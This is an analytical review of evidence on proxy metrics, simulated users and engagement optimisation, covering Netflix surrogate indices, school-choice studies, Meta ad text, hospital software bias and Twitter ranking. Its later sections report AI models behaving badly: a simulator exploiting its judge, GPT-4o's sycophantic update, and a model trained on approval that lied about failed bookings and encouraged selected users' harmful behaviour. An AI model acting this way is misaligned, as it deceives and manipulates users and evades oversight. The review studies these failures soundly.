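Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that simulated and human users gave different answers about whether personalisation works. GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles, and a human or simulated user edited each summary for an audience such as young children. One personalisation method showed GPT-4o the user's last five edits as examples, another kept a running list of the user's preferences, and a third condition had no personalisation. They measured success by how similar the edited summary was to the original, assuming that users change a good summary less.

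When GPT-4o played the user, both personalisation methods (the examples and the running list) beat the unpersonalised version after one article. When people were the users, the running list brought a significant improvement over ten articles, but the examples did not. However, the people who used the list mostly just deleted sentences. The list also loaded more slowly, which may have driven away the more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method helped.

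This is weak evidence that personalisation fails. The researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, leaving 30, with 8 to 13 per method, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The experiment is better evidence that GPT-4o edits differently from people. Its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 88 for people's. Its style was also more extreme and more consistent, which made it easier to learn.

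The similarity score works differently for people than for simulated users. A summary that a person leaves unedited gets a perfect score, whether it was excellent or the person was tired of editing. People's ratings of the summaries correlated with the similarity score at only 0.37.

### When outputs adapt to the judge

A few years ago, researchers found that giving the same text in response to every question could score highly with a language-model judge whose rankings of chatbots correlated with human votes. That correlation was measured on chatbots that answered the questions, so it didn't show how well the judge would score text that ignored them.

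The same weakness appeared when researchers tried to build better simulated users. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a small model to write replies that a judge could not tell from a particular person's. The judge, a much larger language model, compared the person's real reply with the simulated one on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant the simulated reply looked far more human. In early runs, the small model learned to exploit the judge. The researchers then capped the reward, so a rating of 6 or 7 earned no more than a 5.

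They also had people compare the simulated replies with real ones. In chat conversations, people chose the simulated reply 57% of the time (95% confidence interval 52% to 62%). On Reddit discussions they chose it 50% of the time, as they would if the imitation were perfect. The chat result suggests that the model had learned to look more human than people do, which the cap should have discouraged. Wang and colleagues did not test whether agents succeed as often with these simulated users as with people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on τ-bench show that this is a separate question from how human the messages look.

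Training an agent on a simulated customer's approval, as El and Zou trained models on simulated audiences, gives the agent the same opportunity to exploit the grader.

### Which decisions need a correct score

Simulated users can rank systems correctly even when every score is wrong. Suppose agent A succeeds with 78% of simulated customers and 64% of real ones, and agent B with 72% and 58%. A developer choosing between them needs only the ranking, which the simulation gets right. But a company that will close its telephone line only if the agent solves at least 70% of problems needs an accurate score, and would wrongly close the line if it relied on the simulation. Deciding how many staff to keep for unsolved cases also requires an accurate score.

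A simulation can also get the average success rate right but rank the agents wrongly. Suppose agent C asks for missing details and agent D guesses them. Real customers often leave details out, so C succeeds with 66% of them and D with 58%. Simulated customers supply the details without being asked, and C's extra questions sometimes confuse them, so C succeeds with 60% and D with 64%. The average is 62% in both cases, but the simulation ranks D above C. Subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score would not correct the ranking, because the simulator's cooperativeness helps D more than C.

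Some decisions require accurate results for a particular group or person rather than an overall ranking or score. A company that wants to know whether its agent underserves older customers needs a correct score for that group. An app that chooses a chatbot for each person needs correct individual predictions, and the 32% to 40% accuracy in PRISM-X is a poor basis for those choices.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones. The number of conversations needed with people depends on the decision. If an agent's true success rate is about 64% and the conversations are independent, about 350 will estimate it to within 5 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between that agent and one with a 59% success rate requires about 1,500 conversations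 with each. A company that can afford only 350 can find out roughly how often its agent fails, but may have to rely on the simulator for a close choice between two agents. If the agents' success rates with people are that close, choosing the worse one lowers the success rate by at most a few points.

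## Field trials that follow a proxy to the later outcome

A customer can rate a chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, but the company may care more about whether that customer still uses its service a year later. Some field trials record both an early proxy and a later outcome. With enough of these trials, researchers can check whether interventions that have larger effects on the proxy also have larger effects on the outcome.

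A correlation among people does not answer this question. The table gives invented results from trials of four school programmes.

| Programme | Correlation between scores and graduation among pupils | Effect on test scores (points) | Effect on graduation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Career classes | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Longer school day | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Exam coaching | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |

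In every trial, pupils with higher scores are more likely to graduate. Across the four trials, however, the programmes' effects on scores and on graduation have zero correlation. A ministry that funds exam coaching because it raises scores most will raise graduation by 3 points, the same as it would average by choosing among the four programmes at random.

The two correlations can differ because they have different causes. Pupils' scores and graduation may be correlated because both depend on family income and health, which none of these programmes changes, whereas a programme's effects depend on what it does.

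A proxy and a later outcome can be positively correlated across people even when a treatment moves them in opposite directions. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of clicks and purchases on a website. People who click more may also buy more, but making the site more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

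### Two weeks of data in place of two months

The most favourable evidence comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 test versions from tests of personalisation algorithms. The long-term outcome was a daily measure averaged over the 63 days after a member entered the test. The proxy was a surrogate index that predicted this outcome from the first 14 days of the same measure.

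Zhang and colleagues assumed that Netflix would launch a version if its effect was positive and statistically significant. They then compared the conclusions from 14 days of data with those from 63 days, and found that the two agreed about 95% of the time. But a rule that always answered "not significant" would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day effects was not significant.

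The 95% also doesn't fit their other figures. They report that about 86.5% of the effects on the index were not significant, compared with 79% of the 63-day effects. The two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of versions and agreed on at most 92.5%.

The results for launches are more useful. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% had a significantly positive effect at 63 days and none had a significantly negative one. These launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significantly positive effect.

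Missing a third of the good versions may be acceptable if shorter tests let Netflix run more of them. Netflix would need about 1.5 times as many tests to find as many good versions as before, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that two-week tests would leave room for up to four times as many. This assumes that the company has plenty more ideas that are just as good and cost little to test.

The two estimates agree partly because they overlap, since the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day period. Both estimates also come from the same members, so if one group happens to contain more keen users, it will look better on both. The average gap between the estimates was close to zero, but very large gaps were more common than they would be in a bell curve, which matters to a company that picks the highest scores from many candidates.

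Unlike a forecast made from a message's wording, the proxy in this study also recorded what members did after they received the new version.

### When every trial is noisy

A company with many past trials could plot each trial's effect on the proxy against its effect on the outcome and calculate the correlation. But each point on the plot is an estimate, and chance affects both of its coordinates. If the treated group happens to contain heavier users, the early measure and the late one both come out too high. This makes the effects look more alike than they are. For trials with n people each, divided equally between two groups, Bibaut and colleagues show that on average:

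covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance among people

Suppose the true effects on clicks and purchases have a correlation of −0.5, and the chance errors in estimating them have a correlation of 0.8 and vary as much as the true effects. The estimated effects will then have a correlation of (−0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.15, so changes that raise clicks will tend to appear to raise purchases too. With ten times as many people in each trial, the correlation would be −0.38, which has the right sign.

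Running more trials of the same size doesn't help, because every trial adds the same distortion. A company can instead subtract the last term of the formula, because it can estimate the covariance among people very precisely from its whole user base.

Bibaut and colleagues applied this correction to 96 comparisons at Netflix. The slope relating short-term and long-term effects was about 50% steeper when they cut each trial to 1 million people than when they cut it to 15 million, which shows how noisy even a very large trial can be. The correction reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63%. However, they measured that bias against a corrected estimate from the full-sized trials, which assumes that the correction works on those trials.

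Netflix used this approach to build a new proxy from several measures. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), researchers compared it with the old proxy on 123 past A/B tests, chosen because they resembled the tests Netflix planned to run. Netflix adopted the new proxy and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

The best proxy also depends on the size of the trial. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect and the true long-term effect:

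quality = correlation between the true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the true proxy effects)

Suppose proxy A's true effects have a correlation of 0.9 with the long-term effects, but its noise variance is eight times the variance of its true effects. Proxy B has a correlation of only 0.5, but its noise variance is half the variance of its true effects. A's quality is 0.9/3 = 0.30 and B's is 0.41, so B is better. In a trial with 100 times as many people, A is better, because its quality rises to 0.87 and B's only to 0.50.

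Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google tested the method on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. Their best combination of three measures had a quality of 0.302, while the individual measures had qualities of 0.174, 0.258 and 0.030. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, as these roughly did, a proxy with a quality of 0.302 predicts the direction of the long-term effect correctly only about 60% of the time.

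The combination did better on clear results. Tripuraneni and colleagues also counted the tests in which the proxy and the long-term outcome both changed significantly in the same direction, subtracted those in which they changed in opposite directions, and rescaled the result to a maximum of 1. The combination scored 0.666. A company can therefore trust such a proxy more for rejecting a clear failure than for choosing between two similar versions.

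### Test scores and graduation

Hitt, McShane and Wolf (2018), in *Do Impacts on Test Scores Even Matter*, found much weaker agreement in American school-choice programmes. They collected 39 estimates from more than 20 programmes, including private-school vouchers, charter schools (public schools under private management) and vocational schools. Each study reported effects on both test scores and attainment, meaning how far pupils get in education. Many studies gave too little information to compare effect sizes, so Hitt and colleagues recorded only whether each effect was positive and whether it was significant.

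Their counts give the following shares of estimates with a significant rise in high school graduation.

| Subject | Estimates with a significant rise in scores | All other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6 of 11 (55%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Maths | 4 of 11 (36%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |

Programmes that raised English scores were slightly more likely to raise graduation rates, while those that raised maths scores were slightly less likely to. Boston's charter schools greatly improved scores in both subjects but did not raise graduation rates. Vouchers in Washington, DC, raised graduation rates but had no significant effect on scores. Hitt and colleagues conclude that a programme's effect on test scores is a weak predictor of its later effects.

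The data are also consistent with a moderate relationship. Hitt and colleagues calculated gamma, which measures how far two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.20 for English (95% confidence interval about −0.23 to 0.64) and −0.12 for maths (about −0.59 to 0.34).

Counting significant results can also hide a relationship. Suppose every programme raises both scores and graduation, and each study has a 50% chance of detecting each effect. If the chance errors are independent, programmes with a significant rise in scores will be no more likely than the others to have a significant rise in graduation.

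The education magazine Education Next published a series of replies. *Evaluating the Impact of School Choice on Short- and Long-Term Outcomes* objects that the review included programmes only loosely related to school choice. *Are There Schools of Choice That Hurt Test Scores but Not Long-Term Outcomes?* argues that most studies of genuine choice programmes find gains in both test scores and later outcomes.

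The second argument doesn't address whether effects on scores help in choosing between programmes. All four programmes in the invented table raise both scores and graduation, yet the effects on scores are useless for that choice. The objection about which programmes to include is stronger. Early college high schools let pupils earn college credits before they graduate, which could keep them in education whatever happens to their test scores. Excluding such programmes might reveal a closer relationship among the rest. The last article in the series, *School Choice, Test Scores and Long-Term Outcomes*, calls the evidence ambiguous, which is fair given those confidence intervals.

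Research outside school choice is also mixed. Hitt and colleagues cite studies in which teachers' effects on test scores were almost unrelated to their effects on attendance and behaviour. They also cite work by the economist Raj Chetty linking changes in pupils' scores to graduation, teenage parenthood and earnings in their late twenties.

### Intentions and behaviour

Psychologists have long used intentions as a proxy for behaviour. McDermott (2016) gives an average correlation of 0.53 between the two across people. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out that such a correlation doesn't show how much changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006) estimated this in a meta-analysis of 47 experiments in which a treatment had significantly strengthened intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by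 0.36.

The experimental and correlational results agree closely. If the correlation of 0.53 were entirely due to intentions causing behaviour, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations would change behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35 standard deviations, almost exactly the change measured in the experiments. Prestwich (2015) takes the smaller change in behaviour to mean that intentions control behaviour less than the correlational studies had suggested, but behaviour should change less than intentions, because intentions are only one of its causes.

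The match could still be partly due to chance. Some experiments produce a significant rise in intentions by chance, so selecting for such a rise probably makes the average of 0.66 too high. The treatments may also have changed behaviour by routes other than intentions. The meta-analysis left out treatments that didn't strengthen intentions, so it can't show how often a treatment changes behaviour without strengthening them, as a reminder might.

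An average ratio is also a poor guide to a particular treatment. The cash offer in rural Ghana and the video about consequences in Contra Costa County raised intentions to get vaccinated by similar amounts, but only the cash offer detectably raised vaccinations.

### Predicting effects years ahead

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the surrogate index of Athey and colleagues on nine randomised trials in developing countries. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan, and the trials followed people for between 5 and 20 years. The researchers hid the later outcomes, predicted them from earlier surveys, and compared the predicted effects with the real ones.

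The real effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations, and the index underestimated them by about 0.05, or roughly half. Missing measurements could explain the gap, for example if deworming raises income partly through social skills that the early surveys did not record. Bernard and colleagues fitted the predictions to the control groups of the same trials, so a difference between populations does not explain it.

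They also suggest that the predictions were biased because they varied less than the real outcomes. This is less convincing, because any forecast that leaves some of the outcome unexplained should vary less than the outcome. If the early measurements captured the whole treatment effect, the forecast could still estimate that effect correctly.

The correlation between people's predicted and real outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92, with an average of about 0.45. The error in the estimated treatment effect was no smaller, on average, when this correlation was high. As with predicted survey answers, forecasts of individual outcomes can be accurate because they use differences between people that the treatment doesn't affect.

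The index gave more precise estimates, with standard errors about half as large as those from the real outcomes. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating an index estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but this is risky for a single programme. For one version of their preferred method, the bias had a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.089. If the bias is normally distributed, nearly three in ten estimates would be higher than the true effect.

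### Why the proxy works in some trials

The model that Bibaut and colleagues use helps explain the difference between Netflix and the schools:

effect on the outcome = b × effect on the proxy + direct effect

Here b is how much the outcome changes when the proxy rises by one unit, and the direct effect is the part of the intervention's effect on the outcome that does not come through the proxy. Suppose b is 0.5, effects on the proxy have a standard deviation of 2 points across trials, and direct effects are unrelated to effects on the proxy. If the direct effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the outcome is 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation falls to 0.32.

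Direct effects probably vary little when a company tests successive versions of a recommendation algorithm, since the versions work in similar ways. A voucher and a vocational school have much less in common. Tripuraneni and colleagues explicitly assume that past and future trials are similar, treating them as draws from the same population. They warn that this assumption is strong and won't suit every application.

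A longer gap between the proxy and the later outcome gives a treatment more time to affect the outcome directly. A new Netflix algorithm may have few other effects between day 14 and day 63 of a trial, but a school programme can change a pupil's friends, plans and attendance between a test and graduation. Bernard and colleagues found larger errors when more years separated the early surveys from the outcome, but the difference could have been chance. The average size of the error was 0.059 standard deviations for simple interventions and 0.107 for complex ones. This difference is also uncertain because the comparison covers only 16 treatments.

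The value of b can also differ between populations, as the vaccination trials in Ghana and California suggest. Netflix avoids much of this problem by predicting its members' behaviour from that of other members, or from the same members' earlier behaviour.

Netflix had similar interventions, a short delay and a stable population, so we can't tell from its success which of these matters most. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a collection of lessons from industry, reports that practitioners at technology companies distrust short-run versions of an outcome for new products and radical changes. They also distrust them for rare events such as travel bookings, because two weeks of data may contain hardly any.

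A company also needs many trials to find out how well its proxy predicts the later outcome. If it has 20 trials, and the effects on the proxy and on the outcome have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, even ignoring the noise within each trial. With 200 trials, it runs from 0.39 to 0.60. A company launching its first product of a new kind has no comparable trials, so it has to wait for the outcome.

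Even 200 trials may mislead if the company changes how it chooses what to test. The correction that Bibaut and colleagues recommend recovers b only if direct effects are unrelated to effects on the proxy. That condition is plausible while teams propose changes for many different reasons. If they begin searching for whatever raises clicks, they will find more clickbait, which raises the proxy a lot but has a negative direct effect on the later outcome. Estimates that use b from the older trials will then overstate the benefit of the new changes.

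## Deployed systems that optimise social proxies

When an advertiser on Facebook enters ad text, a language model suggests other ways to word it. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, Facebook's owner, trained the model to get clicks, although advertisers mostly want the suggestions to sell things.

Clicks were chosen as the signal because purchases are too rare to learn from. An ad shown 2,000 times with a 3.1% click rate gets 62 clicks, give or take about 8. If one click in twenty leads to a purchase, the ad gets about three purchases, give or take nearly two, which is too few to tell which of two ad texts sells better.

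Some advertisers had already tried several texts of their own with the same picture and target audience. The team made about 7 million pairs of texts from these ads and trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair had the higher click rate. The model was right for about 57% of new pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.22 between its scores and the click rates if both follow bell curves. Some of the errors come from noise in the click rates. If one text's true click rate is 10% higher and each text appears 2,000 times, the better text has the higher measured rate only about 71% of the time.

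The team then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, with penalties for long texts and for moving far from the original model. The score rose reliably, but after a certain point in training the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose a version from before then, the team used a second reward model, trained on different ads, and asked people to compare a few texts. The second model could help find errors specific to the first one's data, but it also predicted clicks and did not measure whether ads led to sales.

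### More clicks

In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave each of 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or an earlier one that imitated a set of curated ads. The new model raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7% (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 13%). A reward model that is right only 57% of the time can therefore be useful if developers stop training early and test the result on real people.

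Some of the increase may not come from better wording. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which gave Facebook's system more texts to choose from, and the system favours the versions that perform best. Advertisers in the two groups also compete for the same people's attention. If ads from the group with the new model took clicks from the other group's ads, giving the model to everyone would raise total clicks by less than 6.7%.

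Jiang and colleagues report results for clicks but not for purchases. Even with 6.7% more clicks, sales would fall if the share of clicks that lead to a purchase dropped by more than 6.3%, for example from 5% to 4.6%. An ad that exaggerates a discount could easily have this effect. Meta could check for it by comparing total purchases in the two groups, much as Netflix compared early and later viewing. Purchases were too noisy for comparing two texts, but pooling them across thousands of advertisers would remove much of that noise.

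### Predicting costs to find the sickest patients

Many American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra appointments and dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used product at one large hospital. They had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers can rarely obtain.

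The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. The optimisation pressure was mild because the software ranked existing patients, and nobody was training a system to produce patients with higher scores.

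At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, as Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains, but hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits per year (4.31 compared with 4.94) despite having more chronic conditions. Comparing average costs would have hidden the problem, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 compared with $7,540).

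Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Chicago Booth reports that the software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of costs and chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure, a reduction that predicting costs more accurately would not have achieved.

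The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy for need. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed illness, so the true gap could be larger. Even a perfect measure of need would not show who benefits most from the programme. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients do, but an extra nurse may help someone with poorly controlled diabetes more than someone with a worse illness that no treatment can improve. A hospital could test that assumption by assigning some places at random and comparing the benefit for patients with different levels of need.

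### What people engage with and what they want to see

Social media companies also need a measure they can predict for each post. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a goal such as keeping users entertained is too general to determine which post someone should see next. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, sharing or spending at least two minutes on a post. The optimisation pressure is strong because a feed shows each user a tiny fraction of the available posts. In Twitter's randomised tests, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with posts in chronological order.

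*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Twitter users wanted the posts that the platform's ranking chose for them. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these posts in random order. Because each person judged both sets, differences between users can't explain the results.

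The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the latest posts, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all posts | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
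| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Engagement had some value as a proxy, since people wanted the ranked posts slightly more overall. But the ranked political posts were much angrier than the latest ones, and people wanted them less. If Twitter had looked only at time spent on the site, it would have seen an improvement.

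Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. These posts were less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked feed, mostly because the new feed removed posts by the other political side and posts hostile to the reader's own side, but posts hostile to the other side were about as common as before. In a variant, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts by favouring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without giving people more posts from their own side.

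The third feed used people's actual answers, but a platform would have to predict those answers for millions of posts from a small number of surveys, then pick the posts with the highest predictions. Choosing the top results of any forecast introduces errors, and the study did not test how large they would be here. People may also say in surveys that they want serious news because they feel they should.

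It is also unclear how long the ranking's effects last, because participants reported their feelings immediately after reading each post. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation after up to three months.

### Records that the system helped create

Companies usually train these systems on records of what users did, but those records depend on what the system showed them. Suppose a new user would click on 6% of gardening posts and 4% of political posts. There is about a one-in-five chance that she clicks on at most one of the first 50 gardening posts she sees. If the feed then drops gardening because of the low click rate, it stops collecting the data that would correct the mistake. Researchers can miss correcting data in the same way when they drop an idea after a low forecast.

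A platform can reduce this problem by filling, say, one place in a hundred with a randomly chosen post and estimating people's interests from those posts. Some of these posts will bore users, which slightly reduces engagement.

Ranking can also change what people do. Users tend to follow accounts that appear in their feed, and authors may write more of whatever gets attention. Even Twitter's list of latest posts therefore partly reflects past ranking, so comparing the ranked feed with it may understate the total effect of ranking.

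*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. The researchers compared the personal values of 715 American X users, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted.

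Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. People in the study mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but replies matched less well, perhaps because people also reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If a user argues with a post, the feed may show her more posts like it.

The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The study had only 961 instances of engagement to analyse, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which implies about 65 replies. X could test the explanation by ignoring replies when ranking posts for a random half of users, then comparing the two groups' feeds a few months later.

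The hospital software could distort its own data too. If the extra care works and reduces costs, patients who received it will seem to need less care in next year's records. A model trained on those records may then give lower scores to similar patients.

Collecting new data after deployment can also help. Jiang and colleagues trained their reward model on text that people wrote, and suggest adding the results of ads the language model wrote. But those results would cover only ads advertisers chose to run. If Facebook showed different texts to different kinds of people, some of the difference in click rates would come from the audiences and not the wording.

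### A test that repeated the proxy's mistake

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In the company's early assessment, this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

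For example, a user might say he will quit his job to sell an app that nobody has tried. A frank reply might score 8 on the main signal and 6 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and predicted ratings have the rest, the frank reply wins by 7.8 to 5.4. If the main signal has only 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.4 to 6.8.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, but within days it began restoring the previous version.

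The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had already been used as a reward in training, as well as preferences between answers and how much people used the chatbot. If people like flattery, they will also approve of a flattering chatbot in the test, so a good result could not show that the answers were good for them. Meta's test had the same limitation because it used clicks to evaluate a model trained to get clicks. Both tests could detect a system that had learned to score well on the reward model without pleasing real users, but not a difference between what users respond to and what the designer wants.

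A different measurement could have revealed the problem. For example, testers could have described plans with a serious known flaw and counted how often each version of the chatbot pointed it out, or asked users a month later whether they regretted following its advice.

In its first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help when bad advice has consequences that users notice, but some users could stay satisfied with flattery for years. The later post promised more relevant changes: OpenAI would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

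OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI could isolate the effect of the ratings by training the same update without them and comparing the two versions.

### Training on approval from simulated users

About five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on user approval in a more controlled setting. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with a small Llama model that its developer had trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations, then repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

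Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but its tool returned an error that the simulated users could not see. Users rated the model poorly if it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, users asked for support with something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and the model learned to encourage them.

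The researchers also ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this because it raises average approval. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful reply raises approval from 30% to 90% among the 2% but lowers it from 80% to 20% among the rest. Giving the harmful reply to everyone would reduce average approval from 79% to 21%, while giving it only to the 2% would raise the average to 80.2%.

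The model could distinguish the groups by the descriptions of their users. Some descriptions called a user gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed such explicit hints. A company that looked only at the average would see a small improvement in approval, and a random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two with the affected users.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead discouraged people from booking,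 which is harder to detect.

These experiments support OpenAI's explanation because they show that approval ratings alone can produce this kind of behaviour. They can't show how often real users would cause it, because the researchers instructed some simulated users to approve of harmful replies, which makes the 2% an assumption. The researchers also describe one of their four tasks as unrealistic. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which real people rated answers, and training on human feedback led models to mislead the raters into accepting wrong answers.

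### Four cases can't give a failure rate

These cases are a poor sample for judging how often social proxies fail in practice. Researchers chose to study the hospital software and Twitter's ranking because they suspected a problem, and OpenAI explained its update because it had gone wrong. Proxies that work as expected rarely get long public accounts. However, some slow or hidden failures may never become public either. The sycophancy was obvious within days, but the bias in the hospital software came to light only because researchers obtained data that most companies keep private. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than these cases suggest.

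Most of the cases also lack the comparison that a company would need to decide what to do. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the software was biased, but doctors choosing patients without software might be more or less biased. Milli and colleagues compared two feeds at one moment, so their results don't show how a year with each would affect users. Meta's experiment was randomised, but its main outcome was clicks.

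A company could get better evidence by choosing ten of its planned releases at random, before knowing how any of them turn out. For each one, it would keep a random 1% of users on the old version for six months, then compare the two groups on an outcome not used in training. It would also have to publish all ten results. Even if none of the ten releases made that outcome worse, the true share of releases that do could still be as high as 26%, using a 95% confidence limit.
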